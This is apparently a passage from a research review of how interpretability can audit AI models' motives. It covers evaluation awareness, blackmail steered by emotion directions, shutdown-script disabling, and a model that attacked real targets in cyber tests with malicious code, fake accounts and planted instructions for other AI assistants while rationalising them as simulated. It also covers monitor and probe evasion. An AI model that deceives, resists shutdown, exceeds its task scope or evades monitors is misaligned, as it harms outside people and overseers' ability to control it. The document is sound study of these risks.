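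Even so, planted flaws are the only cases in which anyone knows the right answer. If an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the tools may have missed it. Planted flaws at least show which tools fail under known conditions, and researchers can make those conditions more demanding. They have varied the training method, added models with no planted flaw and used real company data, and Cooney and colleagues checked that their models' written reasoning contained the beliefs the models denied. No single game has yet combined all of these.

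Most of these games also test whether an auditor can find a behaviour, not the objective behind it. An AuditBench agent succeeds if it reports that a model invents citations, whether or not it can explain why. In the reward-model game, auditors have to find the reason behind dozens of behaviours. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to the Llama replication and asked it 100 general questions, the model admitted to 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter, but it never said that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model.

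## What has looking inside added to investigations of deployed models?

The organisers of an auditing game know the answer, but when a model that a company has released or is about to release does something unexpected, nobody knows why. Investigators have to compare explanations using the model's written reasoning, its answers to questions, its behaviour in altered versions of the situation and, increasingly, its activations. Activations have occasionally provided evidence that nothing else could, but in other cases they added little or investigators didn't need them.

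### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, misbehaved much less than earlier models in the company's safety tests. It was also much better at recognising tests, so it might have become safer or it might have learned to behave well when it suspected a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained its low rates of deception.

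A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so transcripts can't settle whether it did. Anthropic's researchers therefore compared the model's sparse autoencoder features at different stages of training. Features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training, according to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in Transformer. The features were also active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The model may have learned to recognise tests, but it might show the same pattern if it had only learned to be wary of dubious emails in general.

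The researchers then intervened by steering the model. According to Tim Hua, who was working on a similar project, some of their steering directions were sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations. Others came from contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. For these, the researchers subtracted the difference in activations, as in the negation experiment.

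With these directions suppressed, the model wrote about being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda uses this case to argue that simple methods can be valuable. He says that subtracting the difference between two prompts worked, while the field's attempts at near-complete reverse engineering contributed nothing in this case.

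The increase in misbehaviour is good evidence that something along these directions had kept it down in some tests, but weaker evidence that this was the belief "I am being tested". Suppressing a feature for suspicious content could also cause misbehaviour by making a model worse at noticing that an email is manipulative. Researchers also have to compare the increase with the effect of random directions to rule out general disruption. Where suppression made no difference, the model's good behaviour may not have depended on recognising the test, or the directions may have missed part of what it used to recognise it.

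To test steering where the right answer was known, Hua and his colleagues trained a model organism to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. When they applied a steering vector taken from the model as it was before this training, the organism wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained signs of a test. This supports the method, but a habit of adding type hints may be easier to switch off than recognition of tests that developed throughout training.

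Without relying on activations, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a commentary on Anthropic's published test results, that evaluation awareness had some effect in many places but was not the main cause of the model's improvement. He points out that the model also improved on tests that put it in situations it could easily meet in real use and showed no signs of being tests. His conclusion also seems the most reasonable reading of the steering results, since suppressing evaluation awareness raised misbehaviour only in some cases.

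The problem persists in Claude Sonnet 5. In the model's June 2026 system card (the document describing how a company tested a new model), Anthropic reported that it mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. Its internal representations also appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Emotion concepts and blackmail

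In April 2026, Anthropic researchers published a study of how Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, ran the stories back through the model, and used the average activations for each emotion to find a direction for it. To check that the directions respond to more than emotional vocabulary, they varied only the dose in a message from a user who had taken a painkiller. As the dose rose towards a dangerous level, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active.

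Experiments also tested whether these representations influence what the model does. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs in scenarios like the one about the engineer's affair. Adding the "desperate" direction made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" direction made it less common. The effects were similar in programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" direction became more active as the model's attempts failed, and strengthening it made the model more likely to cheat. In some of these runs the written reasoning remained composed, so someone who read only the text would have seen no sign that the "desperate" direction was making cheating more likely.

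These directions therefore affect behaviour, but the study doesn't show that the model feels anything, and its researchers don't claim that it does. The name "desperate" comes from stories about people. Desperate people in stories also tend to have few options and little time, so the direction might represent that situation instead of the feeling. Testing the direction on stories that separate the two, such as one about someone who has no options but doesn't care, would help to show which it represents.

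A cause of misbehaviour also isn't the same as a motive. Suppose the "desperate" direction makes a model more willing to take extreme measures of any kind. Steering with it could then produce the same increase in blackmail whether the model wants to avoid being replaced or to finish the work its user assigned. To tell these motives apart, an experiment would have to vary what the blackmail achieves.

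### Shutdown resistance without internal analysis

Sometimes an experiment of that kind needs no access to activations. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on, which looked like self-preservation.

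Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated the behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. They began with its written reasoning, in which the model treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems. The prompt had given it two conflicting instructions, to complete the task and to allow the shutdown, with no indication of which took priority. A clearer prompt should change the model's behaviour much more if it was confused about this than if it was determined to keep running.

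When the researchers added a statement that complying with the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting. The same change eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When the researchers removed the conflict and just asked Gemini to shut down in the middle of a task, it always complied.

This is strong evidence against a determined effort to survive in those models, under those conditions. It doesn't rule out a weak preference for continuing that a clear instruction can override. Palisade later reported that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism even when the prompt told them not to interfere with it, so the explanation for Gemini may not hold for every model. A team that specialises in activations reached that explanation by reading the transcripts and rewriting a prompt, which takes far less work than tracing a circuit and gives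 a result that is easier to interpret.

### Mythos 5 and the "simulated" targets

In a much more serious case, it is harder to tell whether the model was confused. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked several models, including Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet accessible and switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

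In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also left hidden instructions meant to manipulate other people's AI coding assistants. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the project did not accept the code and that the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

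In its reasoning, however, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed they were, its main failure was a factual mistake, but the failure is more worrying if it didn't believe this or believed it only because it was convenient.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined this question using only text and behaviour in the institute's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Anthropic had already investigated a similar incident and had examined activations as well. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, during a different cybersecurity exercise. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the exercise was misconfigured and it did. Fifteen outside systems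 installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic first said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed.

#### Evidence from written reasoning and questions

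In the PyPI run, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether it could have recognized real systems from the evidence, Anthropic showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies classified 79% as real. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated the evidence as real after 1% of actions, described it as simulated after 72%, and did not address the question after 27%.

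This contrast somewhat overstates the bias. The copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it. They also hadn't seen the instruction that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to discount signs that the access was real. The change in the original model's answers over the run is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this in up to about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure had fallen to near zero, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating.

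The model's answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. When Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model conceded some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%.

Järviniemi and colleagues found the same one-sidedness in the GitHub case. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. But many human programmers use Claude too, so the file doesn't show which the maintainer is. The researchers listed 15 such invalid arguments and counted how often several models used them. Mythos 5 used them more often than the other models, including less capable Anthropic ones, and all of the arguments supported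 the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would presumably have gone in both directions. The institute therefore describes this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task.

#### Evidence from replayed scenarios

Written reasoning doesn't show whether the stated belief affected what the model did. To test this, both organisations replayed parts of the transcripts with different evidence, using another model to simulate the responses so that nobody could be harmed.

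When a task becomes too long for a model to keep everything in view, the model writes a summary of its earlier work. Järviniemi and colleagues edited this summary to indicate, in up to 16 ways, that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. It usually stopped only after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models tested also attacked in some situations where they said doing so would cause real harm.

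Anthropic's replays of the PyPI run gave a similar result. With stronger signs of a real internet at the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, the share of responses in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still took the harmful path about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. When a line in the latest output explicitly stated that the system was a live host on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

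The two sets of results seem to differ on whether clear information is enough to stop the model, perhaps because the information appeared in different places. Anthropic's decisive line was in the most recent output, while the institute's edits were in a summary that the model could act on for up to 50 turns. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder about the scope of the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

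These replays are the strongest evidence in either investigation. They make it unlikely that a sincere mistake about the simulation alone explains the behaviour, because changing what the model said about reality often left its actions the same. But they don't show that it knew the truth in the original runs. A model could choose an action without using its beliefs about reality, and then neither a true nor a false belief would explain the choice.

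#### Evidence from activations

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that the model didn't write down. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) described the model's activations in words. The template lens (T-lens) measured how closely an activation resembled the average activation before a given word, such as "perhaps".

Where the model called its environment simulated, the T-lens found signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The model explicitly described the environment as simulated for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that it was real, although nothing in the nearby text said so. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page while the NLA description referred to a real one.

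The difference on the T-lens is small, and words like "perhaps" could express uncertainty about almost anything, including whether the next command would work. The NLA figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would describe a simulated network as real. NLA descriptions often contain invented details, and "real" is ambiguous. A "real checkout page" could mean that the page loaded properly or looked like the company's usual one, not that the model believed it was on the open internet. Researchers could test whether this representation affects the model's decisions by editing "real" to "simulated" in the description and steering the model with the difference, as they did with rewards and penalties in Opus 4.6.

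Anthropic also looked for rationalisation in 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. It counted an answer only if at least three of five NLA samples described rationalisation at ten or more tokens, and 103 answers (4%) met this standard. Some descriptions included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". But the model was arguing in those answers that it could continue, so the NLA may only have described the text, as Anthropic acknowledges.

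A comparison from another incident partly addresses this. An unreleased Anthropic research model had broken into outside systems during a similar exercise. Asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not, yet in 210 of those it went on with the task. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If that comparison rests mainly on the 15 remaining answers, however, it is weak. At a rate of 10 in 210, the chance of seeing no cases among 15 independent answers is

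(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 0.48

so the absence of a signal would be about as likely as not even if stopping made no difference.

Anthropic considers the activation results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The activation results are consistent with the other evidence, but the case for biased reasoning would be nearly as strong without them. The institute reached much the same conclusion about the GitHub incident without using activation evidence.

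### Why newer models attacked less

In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did so. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models' lower rates come from better training or from recognising the test.

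Anthropic's work on the earlier incidents provides some evidence for the first explanation. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. Järviniemi and colleagues have evidence that makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of the later Anthropic models. After reading transcripts, the researchers also suspect that Opus 5.5 behaved well in the replayed incident partly because it was aware that it might be in a test.

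The same question arose with Sonnet 4.5, and the same intervention could help answer it. Researchers could suppress the newer models' representations of being tested, rerun the scenarios and see whether the attacks return. They would have to check separately that the model still regards the maintainer as a real person, because a direction that separates tests from real use may also separate simulated people from real ones. The model might then refrain from attacking for a different reason.

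### Monitoring models while they work

Companies want to notice problems as they happen, as well as investigate them afterwards. Many of their monitors are language models that read another model's actions and written reasoning. Anthropic tried several on the PyPI transcript. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. A new monitor that reviews written reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because Mythos 5's arguments led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

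A monitor that reads activations might be harder to persuade. It might also detect reasoning that a model doesn't write out, which is a growing concern. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning could more easily keep a motive hidden, so its written reasoning is weaker evidence that it has no such motive. Neither finding shows that a model has a hidden motive.

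Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. In December 2026, Lindsey's team judged these monitors not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. During an actual attack, the rationalisation signal appeared in only 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 denied causing harm. A monitor that required the signal in most answers would have missed the attack, while one that required it in only a single answer would have flagged it. Whether the more sensitive monitor is usable depends on how often it would also flag the same model when it does legitimate security work and correctly explains that its target is simulated.

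## How far could scaled-up interpretability support judgements about motivations?

The investigators of the Mythos 5 attacks learned a good deal about what the model wrote and did, but much less about what it was trying to achieve. Nobody knows how to test a network for motivation in some senses of the word, such as a felt desire. Researchers can test for motivation in the narrower sense of an internal state that favours certain outcomes, guides choices across many contexts, and predicts what the system will do when circumstances change.

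That last condition separates a motivation from a habit. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for food pellets, then gave some of them an aversion to the pellets by pairing the food with nausea. When the rats were returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, those with the aversion pressed less than the others, so their pressing had depended on what they expected to get. Adams later found that rats with much more practice kept pressing despite the aversion.

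A similar test would work on a language model that does badly on a safety exam. If it underperforms to avoid retraining, it should stop once it learns that low scores, not high ones, lead to retraining. If it has only learned to fail exams that look like this one, that information should not change its score.

### From a representation to a motive

To get from activations to a claim like "this model wants to avoid being replaced", an investigator has to establish five things.

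| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the goal | Read it from the activations, with controls such as random labels and untrained networks | The controls score as well |
| The representation affects its choices | Change the representation and observe the choices | Nothing changes, or random edits do as much |
| It works as the model's own goal | Change which actions achieve the outcome, or whose goal it is | Behaviour doesn't follow the outcome |
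| It persists across contexts | Repeat the tests in unrelated tasks and long runs | The effect appears only where researchers first found it |
| No rival goal goes unseen | Search for others and give the model chances to act on them | The model does things the known goal can't explain |

If each of the five claims is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is only 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

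Earlier sections contain good evidence for the first two claims in particular cases, such as the planned rhyme "rabbit". It is harder to tell whose goal is being represented in a language model than in a rat. A model that reads a spy novel has to represent the spy's aims to predict what he will say, so a probe for "wants to escape" might be detecting the spy's aim rather than the model's. Steering doesn't settle the question either, because strengthening an "escape" direction could make a model write like someone who wants to escape, whether or not it had that aim beforehand.

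Internal evidence can also count against a motive. When Goel and colleagues studied a model's wrong answers to users with harmful plans, the errors seemed to come from attention heads that avoided harmful-looking text rather than from an attempt at sabotage.

### Networks that plan in Sokoban

Small networks that play games are easier to study because they have no fictional characters to represent. In the game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play by rewarding it for success, without giving it a search procedure or the rules. It solved more levels when it had extra computation before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

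In the 2025 paper *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for a plan inside the network. For each square of the board, they trained linear probes to read the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it, if either was going to happen. Together, these readings map the intended route. The map became more accurate when the network had more time to compute.

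They then tested whether the network uses the map. On levels with a short route and a longer one, they added the probes' directions to the activations to discourage the short route and suggest the start of the longer one. This could steer the network into planning and following the longer route. In a similar network with 1.29 million parameters, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism. Some channels hold the plan for moving in a particular direction, and learned filters extend that plan forwards and backwards across the board. The strength of the activations works somewhat like an estimate of a route's value and determines which of several branches the network keeps.

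This is among the clearest evidence of planning inside a network. The network represents future moves, uses them to choose its actions and adapts them to levels it has never seen. But the plan varies from level to level, while the goal of getting boxes onto targets is always the same. A probe learns from the contrast between examples that have a property and examples that don't, so it can't find something that never varies. The goal might exist only in the learned filters, with no activation representing it. A language model's most basic motivations could be similar. If they are present on every input, comparing inputs won't reveal them.

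A goal is easier to find inside a network when its target changes location. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner both earned the reward. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers identified eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location, and by editing them they could partly redirect the mouse to other squares. Someone who found only these channels would have known one of the network's goals but been wrong about many of its choices.

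### OpenAI's persona features

Comparing two versions of a model can reveal a property that doesn't vary between inputs, if only one version has it. OpenAI researchers used this approach to study a disposition that appeared across many subjects. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class on security. The model had apparently learned from the implied intent as well as from the code.

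In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared sparse autoencoder features before and after this kind of training. One feature that had become more active responds, in ordinary text, mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the retrained model less malicious. The feature was also more active in models trained on bad advice about health, law or cars, and its activity helped predict which models would misbehave elsewhere. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

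This is good evidence of a single internal cause that affects behaviour in many contexts. But the feature responds to villains in other people's writing and, after a little training, also affects how the model itself behaves. An auditor who sees it active therefore has to find out whether the model is only representing a villain or has taken on that character. The feature is also more like a personality than a goal. Someone who acts like a villain will probably cause harm, but that doesn't tell us which outcome they would give up others to get. The experiments didn't test whether the model would change its methods to reach a particular result. The model trained to exploit reward-model biases comes closer to showing a goal, because it also exploited biases it had only read about, but researchers had planted that objective.

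### The weak hope and the strong hope

How much an auditor needs from interpretability depends on what the evidence is for. Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors, which apply equally to other tools that read activations. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many. It only has to be moderately accurate, and it doesn't have to detect lying specifically, because a signal that correlates with misbehaviour in general would still show an auditor which conversations to read. Under the strong hope, a detector supports claims like "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability", which a developer can rely on in arguing that a model is safe.

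The main argument for concentrating on the weak hope is that we ultimately want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. Cooney and colleagues add that one could probably train a model that has a bad goal but isn't aware enough of the goal to report it. Such a model would sincerely deny having the goal, so a perfect lie detector would not flag the denial. Even the strong hope, if it came true, would therefore cover only goals that a model knows it has.

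The argument for the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may have to represent their goals internally. A model that pursued a plan over many separate conversations without being caught would need to keep track of its goal. Evidence of a goal would also predict future behaviour better than a single bad action, which could be a mistake that never recurs.

Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach. They sketch the argument that a developer would have to make. A red team builds models, some of which lie about their goals, and a blue team tries to catch them. The share of lies that the blue team misses then serves as an estimate of how often the detector would miss a lie by the model the developer cares about. They identify three places where the argument is incomplete:

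- The red team can use only lies that some method can already expose, and making a lie visible to one method might also make it easier for the others to detect.
- A capable model might recognise that researchers are testing a detector. It could then lie clumsily during the test and save its subtler lies for later.
- Red teams have far less computing power than the companies that train the largest models, so they may not produce lies that are as hard to detect.

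Probes can become much less reliable under deliberate pressure to evade them. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for jailbreaks that would also make a model's activations look harmless. Their attacks often reduced the detection rate of probes for harmful requests from 100% to 0%, while 90% of the jailbreaks still worked. A company that repeatedly retrained a model until a detector stopped flagging it might apply similar pressure unintentionally.

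### Why absence is harder to show than presence

An investigator can show that a model has a goal by finding one representation that passes the tests. To show that it lacks the goal, the investigator has to search with tools that would have found it. Let π be the probability of the goal before the search, m the share of such goals that the search misses, and f its false-alarm rate. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the model has the goal anyway is

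πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f))

Suppose π is 20% and there are no false alarms. To get the probability down to 5%, the search can miss up to 21% of such goals. That sounds achievable. If a detector caught 13 out of 13 independently made test models, we could be 95% confident that its miss rate for models of that kind was below 21%. Getting the probability down to 0.1% would be much harder, because the miss rate would have to be about 0.4%, and showing that would take roughly 750 test models without a single miss.

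A detector that does well on planted goals may not do as well on goals that arise in ordinary training. If it misses 60% of those, finding nothing lowers the probability that the model has the goal only from 20% to 13%. Measuring this second miss rate would require a collection of naturally arising goals that some other method has confirmed. The calculation also covers only one named goal. Even if an auditor reduced the probability of each of 50 dangerous goals to 0.1%, there could still be a 5% chance that the model had at least one of them, and it might have others that nobody had thought of.

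In his 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda asked whether we would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure that we hadn't missed a deceptive circuit. One commenter replied that if you understand 99.9% of a model, you can run just that part, so you wouldn't need to know what was in the remaining 0.1%.

The idea is clever because it replaces a search with a construction. Another commenter agreed in principle but said that existing explanations account for no more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that they try to explain. A third doubted that rebuilding activations from sparse autoencoder features gives researchers enough understanding for this, since the exact strengths of the features could carry information that their labels leave out. Many small rules that each make sense might also combine into something that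 doesn't.

The second proposal is to track the trend in deception. Its author expects nearly aligned models either to help make their successors more aligned or to pretend to, so we would only need to know whether the level of deception is low and falling or high and rising. But a trend in detected deception is informative only if the detector catches a steady share of the deception. Suppose deception rises from 2% of cases to 4%, while the detector's catch rate falls from 50% to 20% because models are getting better at hiding it. The measured rate would fall from 1% to 0.8% even though the actual rate had doubled.

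### What the optimists and the sceptics expect

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, makes the best-known case for optimism in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Outward behaviour can't reliably reveal deception, and Amodei compares testing for it through conversation to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants something like a brain scan that would probably find a wide range of problems, including power-seeking and tendencies to deceive. Developers would scan a model, treat the problems they found and scan it again. He says Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years.

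Much of this vision doesn't depend on proving that anything is absent, which is its greatest strength. A scan that found most problems would be very valuable even if it couldn't certify a model as safe. Amodei could also point to fast progress. Researchers had recently gone from a few interpretable neurons to more than 30 million features in a medium-sized commercial model, although Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. The longer forecast is still open, but with 2027 less than a month away, the 2027 goal looks very ambitious. The audits and monitors described earlier don't come close to detecting most problems reliably, even when researchers planted the problems themselves.

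Joe Carlsmith argues for looking inside models because good behaviour may provide almost no evidence about whether a model is scheming, meaning that it behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* puts the probability that ordinary training methods would produce such a model at about 25%, assuming the model is goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme. A schemer and an honest model would both pass the same tests, so passing hardly changes the odds between them, but their internal computations should differ somewhere.

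On this view, internal evidence can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that some internal sign appears in 60% of schemers and 20% of other models. If the initial probability that a model is a schemer is 25%, seeing the sign raises it to 50%, and not seeing the sign lowers it to about 14%. Neither result would justify much confidence, but both are more useful than another well-behaved transcript. Nobody has a sample of schemers from which to estimate the real rates.

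Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Giving AIs Safe Motivations* treats the problem as one of generalisation. Developers can safely test a model only in situations where it couldn't do serious damage, but they need to know how it would behave in situations where it could. The definition of a motivation therefore has to include predictions about changed circumstances. Carlsmith wants researchers to combine tools for reading a model's internals with careful behavioural experiments. This seems right, because the most convincing results in earlier sections usually came from doing both.

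In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that most interpretability methods find concepts, while explanations of what people do depend on attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be. If a tool shows that "engineer", "replace" and "me" are all active, the model might believe that the engineer will replace it, want him to, or want to stop him, and an auditor would respond differently to each. Chalmers challenges the field to develop "thought logging", a running record of a system's relevant attitudes.

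Natural language autoencoders, which appeared the following year, go some way towards this because they produce sentences. Šekrst and Geld challenged them on whether a sentence like "the model believes this is a test" reports an attitude or only describes the input. An attitude may also not be located in a particular activation. If wanting something depends partly on what a system would do in many different situations, then examining one situation in ever finer detail won't settle what the system wants.

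In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doesn't expect current lines of research, with or without interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to high reliability. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI can fake what it says much more easily than what it computes. Nanda objects that people who make this argument see the deep flaws in testing behaviour but assume interpretability has none as deep. Superposition and the errors of existing tools would prevent very confident conclusions even if a model weren't trying to hide anything. He also thinks it's implausible that anyone could be very sure of a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

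Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. His position is therefore more compatible with Amodei's than it sounds, because a tool could detect most problems and still fall far short of 99.9%. Nanda still recommends interpretability as part of a portfolio, because its mistakes should be partly independent of those made by methods that read text. If two methods each miss 20% of cases independently, together they miss 4%. He also says he isn't very confident in his forecast, since a breakthrough could change the outlook.

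In an interview published by 80,000 Hours later in 2025, the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised Nanda's view: the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works.

### The shift away from full reverse-engineering

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems where it can measure whether it has succeeded. It gives several reasons why a complete account still seems far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away, and self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to read. Models designed to be easier to interpret are still too expensive to build at the largest sizes. Much of what now matters also happens over long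 runs, in which a model writes, uses tools and reads its own earlier output, so explaining one step explains little of the behaviour.

The team also thinks it measured progress badly. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations. After six months, it had learned little about whether they would give an interpretable account of any activation. It learned more from tasks that could show its predictions were wrong. For example, it had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and that prediction was mostly wrong.

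Google DeepMind's main example of the pragmatic approach is steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its evaluation awareness, which raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%. The team warns that measurable tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could get a perfect benchmark score but be useless against a model that lies without admitting it.

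Some readers disliked the change. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important discoveries tend to come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. The commenter worried that a generation of safety researchers was no longer trying to solve the whole problem. Others replied that most progress is incremental and that many modest improvements can greatly reduce risk.

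Giving up on a full account of a model's internals matters more for some claims about motivations than for others. An auditor can show that a particular direction makes blackmail more likely without understanding the rest of the model. Showing that no dangerous goal exists anywhere in the model seems to need something much closer to a full account, so giving up on one makes that harder to achieve. The loss may be small in practice, since the ambitious programme wasn't close to delivering such an account, and Google DeepMind doesn't say that other researchers should stop trying.

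Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. According to Lindsey, over the past year the team has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction. Its priorities now include detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

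Part of the reason is that questions about motives have become practical. To investigate a real incident, researchers often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation drove the decision. The team has therefore focused more on motivations, while giving less weight to circuit analysis, the method that was supposed to explain them. In his essay, Amodei had put much of his hope in circuits and expected researchers to automate the search for millions of them. The tools Anthropic now uses in investigations mostly translate activations into words.

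### What scale and automation would fix

Automation would clearly help with the amount of work. If a model has a billion features and an AI agent needs one minute to study each, one agent would take about 1,900 years, but 10,000 agents could finish in around ten weeks. Agents could also try far more interventions than people can, repeat each other's experiments and examine unusual contexts that might reveal a goal. Building hundreds of varied test models, which would take human researchers years, might become routine.

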